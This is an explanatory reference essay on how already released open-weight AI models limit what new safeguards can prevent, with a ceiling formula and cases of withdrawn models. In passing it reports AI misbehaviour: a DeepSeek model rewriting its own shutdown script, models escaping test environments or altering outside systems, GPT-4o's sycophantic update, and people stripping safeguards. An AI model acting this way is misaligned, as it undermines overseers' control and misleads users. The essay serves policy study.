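# How far already released AI models limit the value of new safety controls

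## Released weights and the controls at issue

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces, for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run it indefinitely, and no later law or safety method changes that copy. Governments and AI companies keep devising new safeguards, including rules that AI output must carry a hidden mark, better training to refuse dangerous requests, and checks on who may use a model. These safeguards mostly apply to models released after them. How much they can achieve while older models remain available depends on the harm and on who is trying to cause it.

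Suppose that in late 2026 a man who can install software but has no other technical skill wants to send several thousand people an e-mail that appears to come from their bank. He asks a new chatbot to write it, and the chatbot refuses. But his laptop still holds gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Whether the refusal protected anyone depends largely on what he can get from the older model. The same question arises for people who want a forged photograph, a working cyberattack or help with a pathogen, though the answers differ.

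### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a very large network of simple calculations. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly one point in the network affects another, and during training a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output improves. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, from grammar to the tone in which a bank writes to its customers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, the model on the man's laptop, has 20.9 billion weights in a file of 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. The file is trivial to copy, but training the model took a great deal of computing. The larger model in the same release, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the small one took a little over a tenth as much.

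With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests and get answers through an app or a programming interface. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights released with training data and code. The step from interface to download is the one that matters for new safeguards. People often call everything beyond that step "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider the label too generous because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. These omissions matter much less to someone who wants to misuse a model than to scientists who want to reproduce it, because the weights are the part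 needed to run or alter it.

A company can publish a model's weights and also run the model as a service, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy of 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval for each channel, so a model approved for the hosted service is not automatically approved for download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and another Chinese developer, Z.AI, gives the basic reason for treating the channels differently, which is that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are released.

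Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the start of 2025, needed at least eight H100 chips at about $25,000 each. A smaller version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters, ran on a personal computer. People without the hardware can rent it from a cloud provider, which is often easier but requires an account with that provider. A would-be fraudster can therefore run a small model in complete privacy, but somebody who wants the most capable open-weight model of the year generally has to buy expensive hardware or use a cloud account.

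### Why a patch reaches one copy and not the other

The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it for all users, as OpenAI did in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider's software places before a conversation, which removed much of the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything and could not keep the flattering version by declining the fix.

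*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's release that August of gpt-oss-120b, a model with more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have ensured that anyone adopted it. Bengio and colleagues observe that this is true of open-weight developers in general. At the launch, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could alter the models and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Hugging Face could take the files down, which would hinder casual users, but copies already downloaded would remain.

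Many people want this permanence for legitimate reasons. Solaiman and colleagues say the advantages of a local copy include a fixed version, independence from outside companies and control over sensitive data. A clinic that has spent months testing a model on its own notes, for example, does not want the model to change overnight. The same properties mean that the developer cannot patch a fraudster's copy and nobody monitors what he asks it to do.

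### Where the three controls act

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effect comes with the download. A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any kind of document, including harmful ones. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. OpenAI describes two stages. The company trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Refusal training is fine-tuning of this sort aimed at harmful requests. If declining to write a fake bank e-mail scores well, the model becomes more likely to decline. OpenAI taught both gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content, including illicit advice, and the old model on the laptop may well turn the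 fraudster down at first. But the protection is weak, because people can remove the safeguards in open-weight models quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) warns.

A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that people do not notice but detection software can find. In text it is usually a slight bias in word choice, in images a faint variation across the pixels, and in audio a subtle change to the sound wave. (Some developers also mark the weights themselves to trace copies of a model, which is a separate technique.) At best, a watermark would help a mail service or an investigator recognise that a machine wrote the fraudster's e-mail, but it would not stop him from getting it.

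A provider can watermark output using software on its own servers, which users cannot alter. A developer can also build the watermark into the weights so that it is included in the download, though Tse and colleagues caution that users can remove or circumvent it. A model released with neither arrangement produces unmarked text, regardless of what the law now requires of new models.

Access controls act at the provider's server, between the user and the model. They include identity checks, usage limits, filters on requests and answers, and account closures. The bank-fraud refusal could just as easily have come from such a filter as from the model's weights, and the user would probably not know which.

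This outer layer can substantially change how the same weights behave. In a Concordia AI test reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active. The test covered one model and measured misbehaviour by the model itself, so the figures cannot be applied to fraud. They do suggest that judging a downloadable model by how its hosted version behaves could be a serious mistake. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for anyone with the weights to disable. OpenAI also distinguished the model from the system around it, calling its document a model card rather than a system card. It told businesses that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

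### Three facts with different remedies

Someone can end up using an open-weight model without up-to-date safeguards for three reasons. Old models lack new safeguards, people can strip the safeguards from new models, and developers keep publishing new models that have few safeguards to begin with. These problems are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Removing a model's safeguards is mainly a technical problem. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The work takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do it and republish the model for ordinary users to download and run. A fraudster's lack of training is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks. Several research groups have proposed safeguards meant to survive alteration, but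 Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found through case studies that tests of these methods can easily make them look more durable than they are.

A removable safeguard can still be useful. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the harms and benefits of open release. It assumes that default safeguards deter some opportunistic misuse but also slow down people who use the AI model for defence, such as security researchers. Other things being equal, the safeguards are worth having when the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they delay. The paper sets out this condition but does not measure whether it holds. For bank fraud, that depends on how many people give up after the first refusal and how many look for an altered copy.

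The continuing supply of poorly safeguarded models is a problem of coordination between companies and between states. Özcan and colleagues note that when one company judges a model too dangerous to publish, another can freely publish a comparable one after minimal evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. If every developer in every country followed the same release rules, this supply would end. Such agreement may be very unlikely, but future decisions could bring it about.

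Old models, meaning open-weight models released before a given control took effect, would lack new safeguards even if researchers developed refusal training that nobody could strip and every developer adopted it. A copy of gpt-oss-20b on a laptop would still have only the refusals OpenAI gave it in 2025. As Mcmurchie (2026) writes in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, safety "isn't backdated on earlier models". The most promising defence against tampering, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, has the same limit. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its joint research this resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added later. But developers have to filter the data before they train the model, so filtering can't protect a model that is already out.

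Of the three facts, only this one affects how much a new control can achieve even when it works perfectly on every new model. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face alone hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. These range from tiny experimental systems to models near the frontier, and most of the small ones would be of little use for any serious harm. A user who is refused by one model can choose from the whole stock of open-weight models released up to that date, including modified copies. Stripping a model's safeguards adds to this stock, since an altered copy of gpt-oss-20b lasts as long as the original. If the version on his laptop also refuses to write the e-mail, the fraudster can look for an altered copy.

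## The argument that old models cap new controls

If the fraudster can get his e-mail from a model published in 2025, the new chatbot's refusal protected nobody. Many people who write about AI policy generalise from cases like his and conclude that old models cap what any new safeguard can achieve. The argument has four premises:

- Released weights stay available.
- New safeguards do not reach them.
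- People whom a new model turns away will switch to an old one.
- The old model is good enough for the harm they intend.

If all four hold, a control on new models mostly changes which model people use to do harm, but if any one fails, the control may prevent a great deal of harm.

The claims about the weights themselves are hard to dispute, because a government order can lead a company to switch off a model it hosts, but no order could switch off a file that someone has already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks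 of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Whether people switch depends on how badly they want the result. The mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who will look for a substitute, from opportunists, whose numbers grow as access gets easier. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes people towards less visible channels. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. The survey suggests that office workers will get round a ban when the alternative is an easily accessible website, but it is weak evidence about criminals and even weaker evidence about people installing an old model on their own machine.

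Whether a model is "good enough" depends on the task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives the example of a model that can stand in for a better one at finding flaws in software but cannot carry out a whole intrusion by itself. A model that answers a dangerous request may also not be good enough to help someone carry it out. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The demonstration showed that the refusals were gone, but not that somebody following the answer would end up with a working virus, which the premise also requires.

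### One argument, opposite policies

In the LessWrong post of November 2026, Mcmurchie gives the broadest version of the argument, which is that once dangerous abilities have spread, later advances in safety may come too late to reverse the spread. He expects that by 2035 the safeguards of Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, will be trivial to bypass, while some of its abilities, above all in biology, will be as deadly as they are now. But Anthropic hosts Fable 5.2 and could switch it off long before then. The argument therefore depends on an open-weight model of similar ability, which Mcmurchie says he has in mind. His examples of what such a model might do, including an attack on air traffic control that crashes hundreds of planes, are guesses, as he acknowledges.

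MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who applies the argument to bans: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng concludes that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway.

In July 2026, both sides of a lobbying fight over Chinese open-weight models accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a company statement that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". On the other side, Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Both sides have money at stake. Axios'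 *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling access to closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

MacCarthy describes a common view that safety requirements for open-weight models would be pointless because users can remove the guardrails, sometimes within minutes. He rejects this view by comparing it to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many governments have banned guns anyway and, in his view, made the public much safer. In effect, he disputes the premise that blocked users will switch models. They would need to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach those companies. This seems right about casual users, although a ban enforced through those companies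 would restrict models already released as well as new ones. It is less convincing about someone who already has the weights and a good enough computer. MacCarthy adds that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, for instance by distillation, which means training another model on their output. This shows that open and closed models share a weakness, but not that the safeguards in either do much good.

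A larger group would put the effort into other measures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that controlling which AI systems companies develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and it urges society to adapt. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and even then the effort took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by paying people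 to report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Gomes would build safeguards into the computer chips on which models run.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), agrees that trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. But she criticises open-source advocates who think no further argument is needed. If AI can help someone attack a power grid, the grid still needs defending even if the model cannot be contained.

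Other writers draw the opposite lesson. They argue that if nobody can repair a model after its release, the decisive work has to come before. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that irreversibility makes "every pre-release action all the more important". Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category but wants mandatory pre-release tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues want both safety assurances for powerful open releases and work on resilience, and Mcmurchie calls for more and faster preventive work in general. A weakness of this policy is that release tests for open-weight models have to be right the first time. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that an open model that passes a badly designed test will spread around the world anyway.

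I think the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the two policies suit different abilities.

Withholding an ability from a new model prevents little if older models already have it, so it is more useful to ask how much risk the new model adds. But if no open-weight model has the ability yet, the decision to release one that does is the last chance to keep it out of general circulation. Someone can therefore give up on using model controls to stop fraudulent e-mails and still favour strictly testing models for biological weapons risks.

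The value of a delay is still disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions gain a few months at most. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. If both are right, the defence would not be ready after a delay of a few months, and neither release testing nor resilience would be enough alone.

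### A formula for the ceiling

The argument in words leaves out the quantities that decide how strong it is. The formula below is this reference's own simplification. It gives the ceiling, the largest share of a given harm that a perfectly working control on new models could prevent while old models remain available:

ceiling = u × (1 − s × pS/pF)

- u is the share of the harm that people currently do with new models.
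- s is the share of blocked users who switch to an old model.
- pS is the chance that a user succeeds with the best old model.
- pF is the chance that the same user succeeds with the new one.

Before the control, each user of the new model succeeds with probability pF. Afterwards, a share s of them switch to an old model, where each succeeds with probability pS. The formula assumes that the rest give up. The fraction of the harm from new-model users that remains is therefore s × pS/pF, and the fraction prevented is 1 − s × pS/pF. Multiplying this by u accounts for the harm that people were already doing with old models, which the control does not affect.

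In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 determined people each want to make a sexual image of somebody they know without that person's consent. At present they all use new models, so u is 1, and 90% of them succeed, making 900 images. A perfect control then blocks all of them from doing this with new models. Nine in ten switch to an old image model, and 80% of those succeed, making 720 images. The control has prevented 180 of the 900 images, or 20%.

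Now suppose the 1,000 people are acting on a whim. The models are the same as they were for the determined group, but only one in ten people bothers to install an old one. Those 100 people make 80 images, so the control has prevented 820 out of 900, about 91%.

The last case is a task that only the strongest models do at all reliably, such as breaking into a well-defended company network. In this example, 300 of 1,000 attackers succeed with a new model. After the control is introduced, 900 of them switch to the old model, but each then has only a 2% chance, so 18 succeed. The control prevents 282 of the 300 break-ins, or 94%, even though nearly all the attackers tried to get around it.

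| Case (invented numbers) | s | pS | pF | Ceiling if u = 1 | Ceiling if u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined image abuser | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20% | 10% |
| Casual image abuser | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 91% | 46% |
| Task needing frontier ability | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 94% | 47% |

Setting u to 0.5 halves every result. If people make 900 abusive images with new models and another 900 with old ones, the 180 that the control prevents among the determined group are 10% of the total. A u as low as 0.5 seems unlikely for a task at which old models almost always fail, so the last figure in the table mainly illustrates the arithmetic.

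The result in the casual case depends heavily on the assumption that everyone without an old model gives up. Suppose that half of the 900 people who did not install one find some other tool, perhaps a website in a country with no such rules, and that it works 80% of the time. They would make 360 images, and the share prevented would fall from 91% to 51%. The formula also treats every success as equally harmful, though a cruder fake might do less damage. Real controls are never perfect, and one that stopped six in ten attempts by the determined group would prevent 12% of the harm instead of 20%.

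*Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats a substitute as either adequate or not. The ratio pS/pF allows for degrees, which seems closer to how people use these tools, since an old model may help somewhat, but less than a new one. However, nobody can determine pS from benchmark scores. It is the chance that a particular sort of person completes a particular harmful act, and two models with similar scores could differ widely on it.

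### What the word "ceiling" leaves out

The ceiling is 20% for the image abuser and 94% for the network intruder, so a single figure for how far old models limit AI safeguards would mean very little. For some dangers, old models impose almost no limit. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors. danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that current open models are not capable enough to start this and that developers away from the frontier lack the computing power. If so, pS is close to zero, and controls on frontier development could prevent nearly all of that harm however many old models people keep.

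Ceilings can also fall, some much more easily than others. If the old model's chance of breaking into the company network rose from 2% to 20%, the ceiling for that task would drop from 94% to 40%. If it matched the new model's 30%, the ceiling would be 10%. The casual image abuser's ceiling hardly depends on the old model's ability. An old model as good as the new one would lower it only from 91% to 90%. Convenience could lower it much further. If an easy-to-use app raised the share who switch from one in ten to one in two, the ceiling would fall to about 56%.

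Toner explains that ability tends to catch up because matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper once somebody has reached it, even though training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive. She therefore separates policies aimed at the most advanced models at any given time from policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Preventing misuse usually means restricting a fixed ability. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone whose plot of land is large enough to contain that much in its soil.

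Cyberattacks are a recent example. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached the same level by the autumn. The research group Epoch AI used it to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. Lambert at first saw little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October, after a run of serious software flaws, he largely stood by that view but said he was nervous about it.

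GLM-5.3 came out after Mythos, so a rule in April that bound every new model, including open ones and not just hosted ones, could have covered it. The ceiling on the value of new controls fell in this case because of a new release that somebody could in principle have stopped, not because of copies that were already beyond reach.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* assumes in its baseline that a sophisticated adversary who cannot use a restricted model takes about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, with the same chance of success at every moment. On that assumption, 61% of such adversaries would have a substitute after one year and 85% after two. The share might be near zero for opportunists, who do not look for substitutes. These rates are modeling assumptions that nobody has measured, but they show how a control could lose most of its effect on sophisticated adversaries while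 still working on opportunists.

A high ceiling on what new controls can prevent can still not be enough when a single success is a catastrophe. In the network case, 18 attackers still got through. If the harm were an engineered pandemic, preventing 94% of the attempts that would have succeeded would leave far too many. Mcmurchie's best point is that when millions or billions of people have access to something dangerous, an unlikely act becomes close to inevitable, which a percentage doesn't show.

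The ceiling also leaves out benefits of a control beyond the harm it prevents at a given moment, the most important of which is probably time to prepare. Toner calls the gap between a frontier model reaching an ability and the ability becoming widespread an "adaptation buffer", during which hospitals and power companies can repair their systems and governments can stockpile protective equipment. If a control delayed the spread of an ability by a year, the formula would show no benefit after that year, even though the defences built during it would remain. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions can do much else, but they accept that testing models before deployment could give defenders this time.

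The argument hardly applies to accidents. MacCarthy cites cases in which models misbehaved without being asked to do harm. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Researchers also reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped its test environment. A business that wants working software has no reason to go back to an old model just because the new one is less likely to break into somebody else's network. For harms like these, s is close to zero, and better training of new models could prevent nearly all of the harms those models cause.

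New controls can also do harm. When a fraudster switches from a hosted chatbot to a model on his own laptop, the provider loses a chance to notice the pattern and close his account. Gomes thinks this loss of visibility could outweigh the reduction in risk. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* shows that if well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than small teams of defenders do, withholding a model gives the attackers a longer period of advantage. The formula includes neither harm, so a control with a high ceiling could still be a bad idea.

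## Whether released models can be withdrawn

A few developers and websites have tried to withdraw models after release, and their attempts are the best existing test of whether released weights stay available. Most of the well-documented cases involve image models that people used to make sexual pictures, so they are good evidence about hobbyists and image abusers but much weaker evidence about hackers or people trying to grow a pathogen.

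### The return of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures from written descriptions and ran on fairly modest computers. The New York company Runway created it in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a huge index of online images and captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to sexually explicit images of children, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it down immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images.

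Runway removed its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on Thursday 29 August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of work that nobody was actively maintaining. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the previous month, making it the most popular image generator on the site. Civitai, another model-sharing site, kept its own copy online, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

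Hugging Face download records show that a new page for the model opened on the site at 20:40 UTC on the same Thursday. It belonged to Comfy-Org, the organisation behind a popular program for running image models. Comfy-Org states on the page, titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, that its file has the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes, so a matching hash means an exact copy. Comfy-Org describes the model as several generations out of date and says it keeps the file for purposes such as testing old models.

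*SD v1.5*, a one-member Hugging Face account for "legacy deprecated" models, posted a second copy. Other people then duplicated these copies. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face still hosted a mirror of Runway's page and a duplicate of Comfy-Org's archive.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured downloads of Hugging Face models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The one-member account's copy of the 2022 model received 2.4% of those downloads, second only to the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 2.8%. Comfy-Org's copy received 1.1%.

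Those percentages probably overstate how many people were making pictures with the model. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, and they exclude downloads of models more than a year old because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using. But a re-upload has a new creation date, so the age filter doesn't exclude it even when the model itself is old. Some of the 3.5% may come from automated programs that somebody redirected to the new address.

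Deleting the page may still have reduced downloads. Comfy-Org's copy drew 673,077 downloads in its first year, and the other page listed 2.36 million in late 2025, against more than 6 million from Runway's page in one month. Differences in counting and the arrival of better image models could explain part of the drop. But the deletion was only a small obstacle for a person who wanted the model. In July 2025 a user called aki0327 complained on Hugging Face's forum that an image program could not fetch the model from Runway's deleted page, and another user replied with the address of a re-upload.

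### Civitai's models of real people

Civitai made a much larger removal in May 2025, when it banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) had surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, imitated real individuals. Most such items are adapters, small files that steer a general image model towards a particular face or style and do not work without that model.

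Civitai announced the ban before it deleted the files, and users saved them in the meantime. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a Discord group with hundreds of members and a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. The uploaders gave the files names like "Test model" so that people searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. Users found the models through a separate website, which matched a deleted model's name, old address or hash to its new location.

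Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July 2025, about two months later, a reporter had found just over 5,000 of them, roughly one in ten, on Hugging Face. The count leaves out copies on other sites and on people's own computers, so the true share that survived is higher.

Whether one in ten is a lot depends on what the model does. One surviving copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is enough for everyone who wants a general image generator. An adapter for one woman's face is useful only for making pictures of her, so each adapter that did not reappear may have spared a particular person some abuse. But anyone with a general model and enough photographs can undo that protection by training a new adapter. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 16 adapters or models of specific content creators that, according to the people who made them, were trained on the creators' social media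 posts.

Wang and colleagues looked at a broader set of material, identifying 23,947 image models on eight sites that were advertised by their makers for uses the major sites prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters offered sexual content, and many infringed copyright or trademarks, so "harmful" covers a wide range here. The count treats versions and copies as separate models, and 41% were mirrors that one site had taken from another. Of the 8,318 models the study counted on CivArchive, a site that catalogues models from elsewhere, Civitai had already removed 997 (12%) under its rules. This percentage does not show what share of Civitai's banned models came back, because the calculation does not include the total number banned.

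Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before its ban on depicting real people. CivArchive reacted within a day. Of the models in the study that it added in April, 79% arrived on 24 April.

When the newsletter Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses for the re-uploaded models in July 2025, the company removed some, left others up and did not close the main uploaders' accounts, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face could have removed the rest, so the number of copies still online reflects how much effort the company made as well as how hard copies are to remove.

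### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing them, on a directive from the Commerce Department. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company complied the same day. Customers had no copies of the models to fall back on during the worldwide outage, which R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts at 18 days.

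Anthropic added a new safeguard to Fable 5 while the model was withdrawn. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the classifier applied to all users, and they could not opt out. It also caused more mistaken refusals of ordinary coding requests.

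Switching off the two models did not remove the ability that had worried the government. In one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which also developed the open-weight Kimi K3. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem was minor. But if its tests were sound, pS/pF for this task was close to one, and the shutdown could have stopped only people who would not bother to switch to another model.

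The episode may also have made uncontrolled copies more attractive. R Street Institute argues that the outage helped Chinese developers of open-weight models, and Lawfare reports that the US defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". The government's legal basis was also unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that Commerce had long held that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred.

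Hosted models also disappear for ordinary commercial reasons. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* complains that the public can no longer use the model behind the first ChatGPT. People can still find Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released model from the same period, by asking on a forum.

### Finding an old model and running it

Most people may be unable to use an old model even if copies of it remain on thousands of disks. They would have to know it exists, find a copy, and have software and a computer that can run it.

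To find a copy, people need more than a site that hosts it. The re-uploaded models of real people were all on a public website, but without the archivists' search page, hardly anyone could have told what "Test model" did. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in CivArchive, which relies on other sites to store the files. The Hugging Face copies it linked to came from only 424 accounts. If Hugging Face closed those accounts, thousands of links would break at once, although the uploaders would presumably still have the files. The copies are also hard to police, because 80% of those accounts' repositories had a blank description or none.

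Payment firms can put pressure on businesses. Civitai needed card payments and changed its rules, but a group of volunteers on Discord has no income to lose. Some adapter makers do charge for their work. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 models to a service that made adapters to order and advertised 914 completed commissions. Cutting off payments could discourage people from making new adapters like these, while doing little about existing ones.

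Many people use models without downloading them. IEEE Spectrum describes "undressing" websites, many built on open-weight image generators, that customers could find through Google and pay for by credit card. Wang and colleagues found that 3,928 of the models they studied were available through one commercial service, Runware, which runs them on its own computers. Such a business can filter an old open-weight model's output or stop offering it, so for its customers the model is in effect a hosted one. In the invented example of the casual image abuser, an easy-to-use app cut the ceiling from 91% to 56%. Closing the app would restore most of that difference, even though the weights would remain as available as before.

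Popular old models can stay usable even as the software needed to run them changes, because people maintain them. Comfy-Org still maintains its archive, and in August 2026 Hugging Face's page for one of the mirrors still gave instructions for loading Stable Diffusion 1.5 with current tools. Users can also keep a copy of the old program with the weights. Obscure models are more likely to become inconvenient to run, but few people would have chosen them anyway.

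Hardware matters far more, and large models need much more of it than small ones. To answer at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold most or all of the weights in fast memory. An ordinary laptop can do that for gpt-oss-20b. The software developer Willison (2026) has run a somewhat larger model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, according to the policy centre NSPC Batten (2025). Stored as compactly as those of gpt-oss-20b, they would take up about 410 gibibytes, more than 25 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop.

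An enthusiast might put up with very slow answers from a model that size, but an attacker who wants to run many copies at once will usually have to rent computers. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) sees this dependence as part of a business strategy in which Chinese developers give the weights away and sell related products and services.

Which models count as small or large also changes. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model people downloaded in 2025 was 17 times as large as in 2020, which should push more users towards rented machines. Over the same period, there was a fivefold rise in the use of quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that a large model fits into less memory, usually with some loss of quality. Volunteers often publish these compressed versions, so an old model can become easier to run after its developer has stopped working on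 it.

### Where governments could still act

Khawam argues that, despite the loss of control, export rules can still reduce the risks of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is generally a place where many users depend on a few suppliers whom the law can reach. Copying weights is a poor chokepoint because anyone with the file can do it. MacCarthy proposes enforcing bans through download sites and American cloud companies, which are better chokepoints.

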